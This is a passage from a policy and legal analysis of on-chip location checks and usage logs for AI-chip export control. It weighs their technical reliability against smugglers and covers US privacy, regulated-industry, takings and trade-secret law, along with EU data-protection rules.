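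This success carries over only partly to monitoring. The owner of a phone wants its payment key to stay secret, and a cloud company would lose business if it attacked its own customers, but a smuggler would profit from defeating the hardware. Goodin says SGX was originally meant to stop people from copying high-definition video on their own computers. That is the closer precedent, and a much less encouraging one, since Intel abandoned SGX on consumer machines after six years.

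Independent audits have made the newer designs safer. *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026) describes a five-month review of TDX by Google's engineers, who read the code by hand and also used AI tools. They found five vulnerabilities, which Intel has since fixed, and 35 other weaknesses, bugs and possible improvements. AMD (2026) released fixes for problems found in internal and outside audits. In August, Intel (2026) fixed three more TDX vulnerabilities that its own employees had found, including one rated high severity.

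These audits are good evidence that the makers look for weaknesses and fix them, but weaker evidence that few weaknesses remain. Google's reviewers concentrated on two features of one version of TDX and still found five vulnerabilities.

Outsiders have had a harder time examining Nvidia's system, the most important one for AI chips. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieced together an account of it from incomplete public information and had to speculate about the parts its experiments could not reach. Only the software that connects the chip to the operating system was open source. The later *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* also calls the system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Both teams reported their security findings to Nvidia. An owner without such a team can do little to check what the hardware does.

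### Whether a required check adds a weakness

Luke O'Grady of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law also objects to the Chip Security Act on the grounds that a monitoring mechanism might make chips easier to attack. Makers sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries as elsewhere, so anyone who found a flaw in the mechanism might learn where American military and government chips are. An attacker might even use the flaw to disable chips, which could endanger lives if they ran hospital equipment or critical infrastructure. Older chips could keep the flaw even if the rules later changed. O'Grady cites the Clipper chip, a US government encryption device of the 1990s whose built-in access route had a serious design flaw.

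In *The Chip Security Act: A Bipartisan Solution to Chip Smuggling*, the Foundation for American Innovation (2025) argues that the location check would mostly use what chips already contain. It says Nvidia has acknowledged that its chips can collect and send the necessary data, so a standard firmware update might be enough. A small team of general software engineers built a working demonstration on an H100 in a few weeks with off-the-shelf software. The foundation denies that the bill calls for GPS tracking or kill switches.

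According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, writing for Nvidia, the Hopper and Blackwell generations already have a fused key, attestation and a start-up check that accepts only firmware signed by Nvidia. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists confidential computing on the newer Rubin generation too. Nvidia includes these features whether or not a government requires location checks.

The foundation's reply is convincing for a simple delay check. Its relay program runs on the server, so operators who have no reporting duty don't have to install it. The program could still have flaws, and so could the database that stores the results. Anyone who stole the database might learn the locations of many companies' sites at once.

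O'Grady's objection is much stronger against mechanisms that can read a customer's memory or shut a chip down. A usage log that inspects running programs needs access that an attacker would also want. If the maker built that access into every chip, both American hospitals and foreign buyers would face the risk. The objection also applies to any monitoring firmware that an owner cannot remove.

Reusing existing features also means inheriting their weaknesses. The foundation concedes that software and firmware methods are easier to spoof than tamper-proof hardware, which would probably take significant research and development. A legislator who wants to avoid adding components therefore has to accept a check that a determined owner may be able to fool. Hardening the check would mean adding hardware, which could have its own flaws.

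### Deterrence and proof

The foundation argues that even an imperfect check would deter large smuggling operations, because they would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. Suppose a smuggler diverts 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers, and each server's attempt to deceive the check has a 1% chance of failing visibly. On average, about 12 attempts would fail visibly, and the chance that none would is less than one in 200,000. Even with a 0.1% failure rate, the chance of at least one visible failure would be 71%.

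This calculation assumes the failures are independent. A flaw in the shared software might let a smuggler get past every check in the same way, and scale would then offer little protection. Laboratory attacks can also be very reliable. One of the two November attacks on AMD's processors worked in all 1,000 attempts.

Even when a TEE has been broken, a delay check still requires a reply fast enough to have come from near the landmark. A smuggler who copied a chip's key would therefore also have to keep a machine near the declared site to use it. Usage logs have no such physical limit. If the logging firmware records false data and the key is valid, the false log looks the same as a true one. Baker and colleagues think determined states could probably get around both on-chip checks and devices attached to chips until research advances substantially.

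Location checks can deter some smugglers and help investigators decide where to look, even though they will miss some cheating. The case for relying on usage logs is weaker, particularly when the operator has physical control of the machines.

Neither kind of report can prove by itself that a particular owner did wrong. Suppose a landmark in Hong Kong gets a signed reply within one millisecond from a chip licensed for Johor. Something that can use the chip's key is probably within about 150 km of Hong Kong, but it may not be the chip. The company in Johor could say that a reseller copied the key before delivery. None of the disclosures in the table involved a stolen Nvidia device key, so this explanation might be unlikely. But as Tee and Happel noted, Nvidia did not design its key protection to withstand advanced physical attacks, and an accused owner could fairly ask for more evidence.

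A newly disclosed weakness can also undermine old attestation reports. AMD released its first server fix for one weakness in November 2025 but did not publish its notice until April 2026. Somebody who knew of the weakness before the fix could have forged a report, and a verifier would have had no reason to doubt it. This affects honest owners as well as smugglers, because an old report from a vulnerable machine could not fully clear them.

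The October 2025 disclosure suggested adding location verification to attestation, because a TEE is safer in a reputable data centre. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers, told Goodin that users cannot tell whether a server is in such a place or in "an attacker's basement". But location checks depend on a key that is also safest in a trustworthy building, so somebody has to inspect the hardware. A suspicious reply to a location check can justify an inspection, but a penalty should depend on the inspector's findings, shipping records and other evidence that does not come from the chip.

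## Privacy law: when the state may require location and usage records

A government needs legal authority to inspect an owner's chips or demand their records. In the United States, the main limit is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures and usually requires officials to get a warrant from a judge. European law relies more on detailed rules about personal data. Both protect individuals much better than they protect companies, and most of the chips that worry BIS belong to companies outside the United States.

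### Who can claim privacy

Individuals have the strongest claim to privacy under US law, especially in their homes. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court said that companies do not have the same right to privacy as individuals, and it let the Federal Trade Commission require companies to report on how they were complying with an order. Under that ruling, an agency may demand information from a company if it has authority to ask, the demand is specific enough and the information is reasonably relevant.

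In *FCC v. AT&T* (2011), the Supreme Court held that companies have no "personal privacy" under the Freedom of Information Act, so they cannot use that protection to block the release of records the government has collected. The Act separately exempts trade secrets and confidential business information, and the export control statute requires BIS to withhold most licensing records from the public. Chip owners therefore have less reason to fear publication than leaks or officials' own use of the data.

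Export checks mainly target foreign owners abroad, who have little or no claim under the US Constitution. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when US agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. In a 2020 case about aid groups, it said that foreign organisations operating abroad have no constitutional rights.

The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government and those who act for it. If Nvidia checks locations for its own commercial reasons, its customers have to rely on their contracts and other laws. If a statute required the checks, the Fourth Amendment would probably apply. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches because federal rules required some of the tests and encouraged the others. The amendment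 could therefore still apply if location data went to companies instead of officials, as supporters of the Chip Security Act propose.

### Beepers, cars and phones

The Supreme Court's first location-tracking cases involved radio beepers. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police hid a beeper in a drum of chloroform, with the seller's consent, and followed the car carrying it to a cabin. The Court held that this was not a search, because anybody could have watched the car on public roads.

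A year later, in *United States v. Karo*, agents used a beeper to track a can of ether into private houses. The Court held that this was a search because the beeper revealed something about the inside of a home that nobody could see from the street. It found no search while the can was in a commercial warehouse, because the beeper showed only that the can was somewhere in the building, but said the result would have been different if the beeper had pointed to a particular locker. By that reasoning, a delay check that places a chip within 80 km of a landmark reveals very little, but a record of which customer's rack holds the chip might reveal enough to count as a search.

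In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed it for four weeks. The Court held that physically attaching a device to someone's property to gather information is a search. It distinguished *Karo*, where the suspect had received a can with a beeper already inside. An AI chip that leaves the factory with a location check resembles the can. Firmware that adds the check to a chip someone already owns looks more like the tracker on the car. It is unclear, however, whether a court would treat a software update as a physical intrusion.

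*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) concerned records that phone companies already held. Police had obtained 127 days of a suspect's location records without a warrant, and the Supreme Court ruled that this was a search even though the records belonged to the companies. It reasoned that people carry their phones everywhere, so the records give a detailed picture of their lives.

In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court extended this protection to records covering much shorter periods. After a bank robbery in Virginia, police obtained a "geofence" warrant that required Google to search for every phone within 150 metres of the bank during the hour around the robbery. Google first supplied anonymous data, then two hours of movements for a shorter list of phones, and finally the names of three users, including Okello Chatrie. Google's records gave a phone's position to within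 about 20 metres and averaged 720 readings a day, compared with 101 in *Carpenter*.

The Court held by six votes to three that the police had conducted a search. It rejected the government's arguments that the records covered only a short time and that Chatrie had chosen to share them with Google. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The majority did not decide whether the warrant was valid, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes, so lower courts still have to work out when police may search by area.

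BIS could ask a landmark operator to list every chip that had answered a Hong Kong server within one millisecond during the past week. Like the Virginia police, BIS would start from a place instead of a suspect, and the list might include chips that were there lawfully.

However, the Court was concerned with what location records reveal about people. A phone goes with its owner into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters, while a server stays in its rack. A year of monthly checks on 1,000 chips could reveal that a company had opened a new site, but not where any employee had spent the night. *Chatrie* therefore protects most chip owners less than its strong language about location records might suggest. It would matter much more if the chip were in somebody's home or its records showed what a particular person was doing.

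### Required trackers in trucks and boats

A regulator who wants records from a whole industry is not investigating a particular suspect. Three federal appeals courts have reviewed industry-wide rules that required businesses to install trackers in their own equipment. These cases are much closer to the proposals for AI chips than any police investigation is.

In all three cases the government relied on an exception for "closely regulated" industries, in which owners are supposed to expect official oversight. The Supreme Court has recognised only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. Even in these industries, a search without a warrant must meet three conditions from *New York v. Burger* (1987), a junkyard case. The government must have a substantial interest, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the rules must give owners notice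 and limit officials' discretion enough to substitute for a warrant.

| | Trucks | Charter boats | Lobster boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the device records | Time, location, engine hours, mileage, and who is driving which truck for which company | GPS position | GPS position and time |
| How often | At engine start, at each change of duty status and hourly while driving | At least hourly, day and night, with limited exceptions in port | Every minute at sea, every six hours in dock |
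| Precision of location | Within about a mile | Exact position | Exact position |
| Who receives the data | The trucking company, with officials able to inspect it | The federal government | The state of Maine |
| Who won | The government, in 2016 | The boat owners, in 2023 | The government, in 2025 |

Truck drivers have had to record their working hours since the 1930s, so that exhausted drivers stay off the road. They used paper logs, which were easy to falsify, and in 2012 Congress ordered most trucks to carry electronic ones. The Seventh Circuit's *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Ass'n v. United States Department of Transportation* (2016) upheld the resulting rule, which affected an estimated 3.5 million drivers. The court found that trucking was closely regulated and that the new logs recorded essentially the same information as the old ones. Officers could inspect only the log and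 could use it only to enforce the limits on working hours. In 2017 the Supreme Court declined to hear the drivers' appeal.

The Seventh Circuit also said that the search happens when an official reads the log, not when the device records it. This favours designs in which a chip's owner keeps the usage log until an inspector has a reason to ask for it. By contrast, both sides in the lobster case treated the tracking as the search, because the device sent each position directly to the state.

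Chip legislators could learn from the history of the truck rule. In 2011 the same court struck down an earlier version because the agency had not made sure, as Congress required, that employers couldn't use the devices to harass drivers. The next version let drivers mute the device while they slept, kept the original record whenever somebody edited it, and created a complaint process. The agency also left the data with drivers and their employers. These protections existed largely because Congress had addressed harassment and privacy in the statute, which gave drivers requirements they could enforce in court.

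In *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. United States Department of Commerce* (2023), the Fifth Circuit sided with charter-boat captains in the Gulf of Mexico and set aside a rule that would have made them transmit their position at least once an hour, even on private trips. The device cost $3,000 plus $40 to $75 a month, so first-year costs would have been about 13% to 15% of a typical owner's net income of $26,000. The government would have learned mainly when boats left the dock, which captains already had to report, and the government's lawyer could not name one false report. Charter boats accounted for about 0.2% of fishing in the Gulf.

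The court held that the fisheries statute did not authorise the tracking, and that the agency had failed to weigh the "massive privacy cost" or answer Fourth Amendment objections. It added that the rule very likely violated the Fourth Amendment, but it did not decide that question, and only two of the three judges joined the constitutional discussion. Those two judges considered charter fishing a separate industry from commercial fishing, with no comparable history of warrantless searches.

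Maine's lobster boats carry the most intrusive of the three devices. A boat that spends ten hours at sea sends 600 positions to the state, including on days when its owner is not fishing. Frank Thompson and four other lobstermen sued, and the First Circuit ruled for Maine in *Thompson v. Wilson* (2025). ABC News' *Supreme Court declines to hear case of a lobster fisherman* (2026) reports that the justices refused Thompson's appeal on 5 October 2026, which leaves about 1,200 permit holders subject to tracking. The refusal does not mean the justices agreed with the ruling.

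Maine conceded that the tracking was a search, and the lobstermen conceded that their industry was closely regulated. Thompson tried to withdraw the lobstermen's concession on appeal, but the court wouldn't allow it. The ruling is therefore weak authority for calling any new industry closely regulated.

Challenging Maine's tracking of fishing boats, Thompson argued that the state could have recorded their positions less often or tracked them only while they fished in federal waters. The court replied that warrantless searches must be necessary, but that the method need only reasonably serve the government's interest. If other courts agree, a chip owner in a closely regulated industry could not defeat a rule requiring exact locations by showing that a yes-or-no location check would be enough. Owners would then have to rely on legislators and agencies to choose privacy-preserving designs.

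The lobstermen also objected that the tracker could collect more than location data, a concern familiar to chip owners who distrust firmware updates. The Maine Department of Marine Resources (2026) told the Supreme Court that the device "solely transmits the vessel's position". Courthouse News Service reports that the hardware can also record audio, although Maine denies using that feature. The First Circuit relied on what the rule allowed the state to collect, not on what the device could collect. The Cato Institute, which supported Thompson, also objected that the government could keep the record and search it indefinitely.

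### Are AI chips closely regulated?

The answer would probably depend on how a court defined the industry. The United States has required licences for many exports since the 1940s, so a company that exports AI chips should expect BIS to ask where they went. Data centre operation has no similar history of licensing. The Fifth Circuit warned against defining an industry too broadly, and under its approach a hospital would not become part of the export industry by buying the same chips as a foreign cloud company.

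A short history of regulation need not defeat the government's case. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the mining case, the Supreme Court observed that a rule based only on how long an industry has been regulated would exempt new and dangerous industries, such as nuclear power, from warrantless inspection. The government could make the same argument about the most capable AI systems, but it would be harder to make about every machine that contains an H100, because most of those machines do ordinary work.

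The purpose of location checks may also put them outside the exception, which covers searches whose main purpose is not ordinary crime control. The checks exist largely to catch smugglers, who may go to prison. The First Circuit dismissed comparisons with *Carpenter* partly because the lobster rule was not meant to uncover crimes. BIS could reply that the inspections upheld in *Burger* were meant to find stolen cars, and that it would also use location data to decide on future licences.

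BIS might avoid the privacy question by making location checks a condition of each export licence. The Supreme Court said in *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904) that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations, so an exporter who objects to the condition has a weak claim to the licence. But the exporter's consent does not bind the chip's later users.

The charter captains won largely under the Administrative Procedure Act, which makes agencies respond to public comments and lets courts overturn arbitrary rules. Owners would also struggle to repeat that victory because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of BIS's export control work from those provisions. A court could still hear a constitutional challenge, or a claim that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers, but owners could not easily defeat an export rule by showing that BIS had ignored the harm to privacy. Congress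 would first have to pass a law requiring BIS to consider that harm.

### Records that companies must keep and hand over

A government can also require owners to keep their own records and produce them later. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court reviewed a city rule that required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked. The Court held that hotels were not closely regulated and that a hotelier must have a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before being punished for refusing. The duty to keep the register remained in force.

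A rule on chip inventories could work the same way. An American cloud company would record where its chips were, BIS would ask for the record, and the company could challenge the request before handing it over. If BIS feared that the company would alter the record in the meantime, it could seek a warrant without telling the company first, as the Court said the Los Angeles police could have done. BIS would have less need for such a warrant if the company kept a signed log that would reveal any changes.

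*California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974) allows the government to require some reports automatically. The Court upheld rules under the Bank Secrecy Act that made banks keep records of customers' transactions and report cash transactions above $10,000. Two justices in the majority warned that much broader reporting would raise serious constitutional questions, because financial transactions can reveal much about a person's activities and beliefs.

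Just as it requires banks to report large cash transactions, the government could probably require American companies to report training runs above a high threshold, such as 10²⁶ operations. The rule would cover a small number of large businesses, and each report would contain a few relevant figures. A rule requiring an hourly feed of every customer's work would be much harder to defend, because it would resemble making banks report every purchase.

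A customer who rents a chip may also have a claim to records that the cloud company holds. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that bank customers had no Fourth Amendment interest in their banks' records, and a monthly total of chip-hours closely resembles a bank record. But in *Chatrie* the Court compared location histories to emails and documents, which people reasonably regard as their own even when they store them on Google's servers. A customer's training data and model weights seem closer to those documents than to bank records. Shavit's proposal would require the company to keep copies of parts of its customers' models, and if an inspector opened them without a warrant, the customers as well as the company would probably challenge the search.

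### European data protection

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identified or identifiable person. It does not protect companies as such, so it does not cover a list showing that a cloud company runs 4,000 chips in Frankfurt.

A chip's serial number becomes personal data when whoever holds the number has a realistic way to link it to a person. The EU's Court of Justice applied this test to vehicle identification numbers in a 2023 dispute between a German trade association and the truck maker Scania. It held that if a vehicle belongs to a person, its number is personal data for anyone who can reasonably find out who that person is. In *Breyer* (2016), the court had reached a similar conclusion about website visitors' changing network addresses, because the website's operator had legal means to identify visitors with the internet provider's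 help. A location check that records a home user's network address may therefore collect personal data even if it never records a name.

In September 2025 the court held that coded data are not automatically personal data for everyone who receives them. The case concerned comments that an EU banking agency had collected from shareholders and creditors and passed to the consultancy Deloitte under code numbers. The ruling gives some legal support to splitting custody. A landmark operator that knows only that chip number 7314 passed its check may hold no personal data, provided it has no realistic access to the registrar's list of owners. The registrar does hold personal data, because it can look up the names of individual owners.

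Usage logs fall under the GDPR more often than location records do, because they can describe people who do not own the chip. If a log shows that a named researcher started a training job, the entry is information about the researcher, even though the university owns the hardware. Removing names may not make the log anonymous if only one person uses a particular chip. Medical scans receive additional protection as health data.

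When the GDPR applies, an organisation needs a legal ground for collecting data, must state its purpose, and may not collect more than it needs or keep the data longer than necessary. These limits address the fear that monitoring will expand later. A US statute would not by itself provide the legal ground, because a "legal obligation" under the GDPR must come from EU or member-state law. Nvidia would probably have to show that it has a legitimate interest in the check that the person's rights do not outweigh. An order from a US agency would not automatically justify sending the data to the United States. Fines for serious breaches can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

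European companies have some protection elsewhere in the law. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2002, in *Société Colas Est v. France*, that the right to respect for the home can extend to business premises. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, also gives business users some control over data from connected equipment. But it excludes products whose main function is to process data for someone other than the user, which seems to include servers that a cloud company rents out. A company that runs chips only for its own work may have a better claim under the Act.

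### Four cases

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia receives 1,000 chips on condition that they report their location once a month when checked. The company is foreign and its chips are abroad, so the Fourth Amendment almost certainly does not protect it. Malaysia's Personal Data Protection Act protects individuals, not companies, and does not bind the country's federal or state governments. In practice, the company would rely on its contract with the seller and any limits US legislators impose.

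Requiring a usage log as well could create legal problems that the monthly location check would not, even though the same company would own the chips. The Malaysian company's employees and individual customers would have claims under Malaysian law, and a European hospital that rented the company's chips would remain responsible under the GDPR for its patients' data. An American customer might try to invoke the Fourth Amendment if US officials obtained the customer's files from the company.

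A private university in the United States is in a stronger position because it bought its chips at home, holds no export licence and does not belong to an industry that courts have treated as closely regulated. Under *Morton Salt*, an agency authorised by Congress could probably still require it to report each year how many advanced chips it had and where they were. The university would be entitled to a chance to contest a broader demand, as the hotels were in *Patel*. Requiring a continuous record of what each researcher was computing could also raise a First Amendment free-speech problem, because it could discourage people from working on unpopular subjects. A state university might have a weaker Fourth Amendment claim of its own because it is part of a government, but its students and staff would keep theirs.

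An owner with one high-end card at home has the strongest privacy claim. Knowing that the card is within 80 km of a landmark reveals almost nothing about the house, but minute-by-minute readings of the card's load could show when its owner was awake or away. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they measured the heat coming from a house. The Seventh Circuit applied similar reasoning to electricity meters in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018). It held that recording a home's power use every 15 minutes was a search, but a reasonable one, because the city wanted the data to run its grid rather than to prosecute anyone.

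An export check would be harder to justify on that basis, because its purpose is to find lawbreakers. Accepting a card with the function already built in would not necessarily end the owner's privacy claim. In *Karo*, the suspect had accepted the can with the beeper inside, and the Court still required a warrant to monitor it in a house. The GDPR would also protect a European owner, because the seller could often link the card's number to an order or a warranty.

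The trackers that US agents hid in some chip shipments raise different issues. Agents used them only in selected shipments under investigation, according to an August 2025 Reuters report carried in The Citizen's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments* adds that investigators have used the method for decades on other controlled goods, such as aircraft parts. Reuters' sources said the trackers were usually in the packaging of Dell and Super Micro servers. Some were inside the servers, according to Crouse (2025) in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Nvidia said it does not install secret trackers in its products, and that Dell said it was not aware of the government's programme.

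Whether such a tracker is legal depends on who owned the shipment when agents hid the device, where the shipment went and whether a judge had approved. If the American seller consented before the buyer took ownership, *Knotts* and *Karo* suggest that hiding the tracker was not a search. If the seller did not consent, the seller would have a better argument under *Jones* than the buyer would. Courts have generally let officials search goods leaving the country without a warrant, but those rulings do not clearly cover weeks of tracking afterwards. Fortune (2025) reports that it is unclear who installs the devices or where along the route, so people outside the investigations cannot say how these rules apply to a particular shipment.

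A foreign buyer would have little chance of challenging the tracking in a US court once the shipment reached a warehouse in Malaysia, although Malaysia might object to an American investigation on its territory. If the shipment went to a house in Texas instead, agents would need a warrant to keep monitoring it there. Federal rules limit a tracking warrant to 45 days at a time and require officers to notify the person tracked within ten days after the tracking ends, unless a judge allows a delay.

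A hidden tracker affects only the shipments that investigators select, whereas an on-chip check would apply to every licensed chip for as long as the check ran, though owners could at least challenge the rule requiring it. A tracker hidden in the packaging stops following the chips when somebody throws away the box, but one hidden inside a server could keep reporting from a customer's data centre long after the delivery under investigation.

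## Property law: who controls a chip after it is sold

An owner with no privacy claim against monitoring can still object that the chip is private property. US law requires the government to pay for property it takes and limits what manufacturers can do with goods they have sold. These rules give owners fairly strong grounds for objecting when someone seizes or damages a chip, but much weaker grounds for objecting to a chip that sends a few signed messages.

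### The rights that make up ownership

Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of rights. The table lists six of these rights and shows how four kinds of mechanism would affect each one if the data-centre company in Johor owned its chips outright.

| Right | Monthly location check | Detailed usage log | Random return request | Remote disabling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possess | Unaffected | Unaffected | Lost for days | Company keeps an idle chip |
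| Use | Almost unaffected | Some slowing or pauses | Lost for days | Lost while the chip is off |
| Exclude others | An outside server gets replies | A monitoring program may read memory | Inspectors handle the chip | An outsider holds a control |
| Alter | Company must keep the checking software | Company must keep the logging firmware | Chip must stay recognisable | Company must keep the control in place |
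| Resell | Next owner inherits the checks | Next owner inherits the log | Next owner inherits the duty | Next owner may fear a shutdown |
| Keep secrets | Reveals fleet size and moves | May reveal customers' work | Reveals little | Need not reveal anything |

Export law already forbids some chip resales, whether or not the chip reports them. An owner who lost only the right to resell would have a weak claim to compensation. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court let the government ban the sale of eagle feathers without compensating the traders, who could still keep the feathers or give them away. Courts have protected the right to exclude others more strongly, so most of the argument over monitoring depends on that right.

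### When the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. If a rule only restricts how owners use their property, courts usually weigh the owner's financial loss and reasonable expectations, and the character of the government's action. This balancing test comes from *Penn Central* (1978), and owners seldom win under it. They are much more likely to win if they can show a physical occupation of their property.

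In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp* (1982), a New York landlord challenged a state law that made her accept a television company's equipment on her roof, usually for a single payment of $1. The equipment included about 30 feet of cable less than half an inch thick. The Court held that a permanent physical occupation is always a taking, regardless of its size or benefit to the public. In dissent, Justice Harry Blackmun accused the majority of a "formalistic quibble" and put the space occupied at an eighth of a cubic foot.

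*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) extended automatic compensation to some temporary entries. The Court ruled 6–3 for farms that California had required to admit union organisers for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules California farms can keep union organizers off private land* (2021), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the access was "not germane to any benefit provided to agricultural employers" or to any risk to the public.

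If the government seizes chips, it makes little difference that they are movable goods rather than land. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a programme that required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year and 30% in the next. The Court held that the government must pay "when it takes your car, just as when it takes your home".

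### The argument that required monitoring is a taking

An owner could combine these cases into the following argument:

1. An AI chip is private property, with the same protection against physical appropriation as land.
2. A required monitoring program physically occupies part of the chip, because it takes up memory and processing time.
3. The occupation is permanent, because it lasts as long as the chip is in use.
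4. The government must pay even if the program is tiny and a private company runs it.
5. The owner did not give up the right to payment by buying the chip or applying for a licence.
6. The government therefore owes the owner compensation.

*Horne* supports the claim about movable property. *Loretto* supports the claims about permanence, size and private operators, since New York's law applied only while the building remained residential and the equipment belonged to a cable company. The landlord in *Loretto* had bought her building with a cable already on the roof, so someone who buys a chip with the monitor already inside might still have a legal claim.

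The claim that software physically occupies a chip is much weaker. The Supreme Court has never applied its occupation rule to software, and in *Loretto* it stressed the bolts and screws that fixed the cable equipment to the building. It also said that states could still make landlords install smoke detectors and mailboxes. It added that the result might have been different if the landlord had owned the equipment and could decide where it went and how to comply with the rules.

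That distinction suggests that the monitor's design matters. A location program that the owner installs, inspects and can move to another server resembles a smoke detector. Firmware that only Nvidia can change is more like the cable company's box, although a court might still treat it as an ordinary part of a regulated product.

The government's best reply is that it licenses exports and may attach conditions to a licence. Kelley Drye's *Supreme Court Decision in Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid May Provide Businesses* explains that access to property is not a taking if the government requires it in return for a benefit and the access is reasonably connected to that benefit. A location check easily passes that test when the licence specifies where the chip must stay. A log of every customer's work is less closely connected to such a licence, though the connection is stronger if the licence also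 restricts who may rent the chip remotely.

Owners could answer that selling lawful goods is not a favour from the government. The Court accepted that argument in *Horne*, where the government had argued that unhappy growers could sell their grapes for wine instead. But the Court distinguished raisins, "a healthy snack", from pesticides, whose makers need a permit because the product is dangerous. BIS would argue that advanced chips are more like pesticides. It could also cite *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), in which the Federal Circuit let the government revoke permits to import rifles without compensating the importer.

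The reply is weaker if the owner receives nothing in exchange. In *Valancourt Books, LLC v. Garland* (2023), the Copyright Office had demanded free copies of hundreds of books from a small publisher, which faced fines if it refused. The government called the copies a fair exchange for copyright protection. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, because authors get copyright automatically and the publisher would have kept it without sending any books.

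A company that exported its chips in 2024 under an ordinary licence could make a similar argument if BIS ordered it to add monitoring in 2027, unless the licence had reserved that power. An American university that never needed a licence could also make it. However, the D.C. Circuit ruled only on printed books and left open whether demanding electronic copies would be a taking. A signed message from a chip is closer to an electronic copy than to a book, because the owner gives up no physical object by sending it.

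An owner who won in court would probably get money rather than an end to the monitoring. Courts normally measure compensation by market value, and a few megabytes of a chip's memory have almost none, so the owner would have to show that the monitoring made the chip less valuable. If a monitored $25,000 chip sold for 4% less than an unmonitored one, the loss would be $1,000 per chip, or $1 million for the 1,000 chips in Johor. If buyers did not care about the monitoring, the compensation might be close to the landlord's $1.

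The company in Johor would probably not get that far. In *Atamirzayeva v. United States* (2008), an Uzbek citizen brought a takings claim over the loss of a cafeteria in Tashkent, which she blamed on the US embassy. The Federal Circuit rejected the claim because she had no substantial connection to the United States. A foreign company would need to show a stronger connection than owning chips from an American designer.

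### Business secrets in the government's hands

An owner may have a better property claim to the information in a report than to the memory the monitoring program occupies. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto objected to the Environmental Protection Agency using and publishing test data the company had submitted to register its pesticides. The U.S. Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, but that Monsanto's right to compensation depended on what the law guaranteed when the company submitted the data.

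From October 1972 to September 1978 the pesticide statute had guaranteed confidentiality, so the agency would have to pay if it broke that guarantee. The Court found no taking in the earlier period, when the government had made no such promise, or in the later one, when companies knew from the statute that the agency might disclose their data. It reasoned that a company makes a voluntary exchange when it knows the conditions and still submits its data in return for permission to sell.

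An exporter who accepted a licence stating that BIS might share chip counts with other agencies would have little ground for complaint if it did. The exporter would have a strong claim if BIS promised to keep usage logs confidential and then gave them to a competitor. But the Court protected only the competitive value of a secret, so a smuggler could not demand compensation for being exposed by an accurate log.

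The voluntary-exchange argument does not apply to a hospital that rents chips in Johor, because the hospital receives no licence in return for the monitoring. If a log exposed the hospital's trained model, the exporter's consent should not decide the hospital's claim.

In *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, Musser (2026) expects more disputes of this kind because AI companies rely heavily on trade secrets. Copyright requires a human author, which model weights lack, and many training improvements are too general to patent. xAI has already used the takings argument against a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal court refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that the summaries threatened any real secret, and xAI appealed.

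Musser found only one case in which a court struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets, *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, which concerned a Massachusetts law on tobacco ingredients. The two judges in the majority disagreed about the reason. Musser advises regulators not to promise secrecy if they may later need to publish the information, and to let companies seek compensation through arbitration. The first suggestion would save the government money at owners' expense, so owners should want a written promise of secrecy with a penalty for breaking it.

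Owners need such promises from Nvidia too. Trade secret law protects information only if its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that streams its load figures to a supplier without a confidentiality agreement may struggle to show that it took such steps.

### The hardware and its firmware

A buyer usually owns a chip outright but uses its firmware under a licence. For the hardware, the leading US case is *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017). Lexmark sold printer cartridges at a discount of about 20% to customers who agreed to use them once and return them only to Lexmark. Impression Products refilled and resold the empty cartridges, and Lexmark sued for patent infringement. The Supreme Court held that Lexmark's patent rights in a cartridge ended when Lexmark sold it, even if the sale was abroad. Lexmark could still enforce its contracts, but only against the customers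 who had signed them.

Nvidia could write a location check into its sales contracts, but it could not use its patents to impose the check on later buyers. This seriously weakens export enforcement, because a diverted chip often passes through several resellers. A company that wanted lasting control could lease its chips instead, because it would remain their owner.

Makers keep more control over software. In *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that a buyer of used copies of a design program could not resell them, because Autodesk had only licensed the copies and had restricted their use and transfer. Buyers have stronger resale rights in the EU. In *UsedSoft v. Oracle* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that granting permanent use of a copy of a program for a fee counts as a sale, so the customer may resell the copy.

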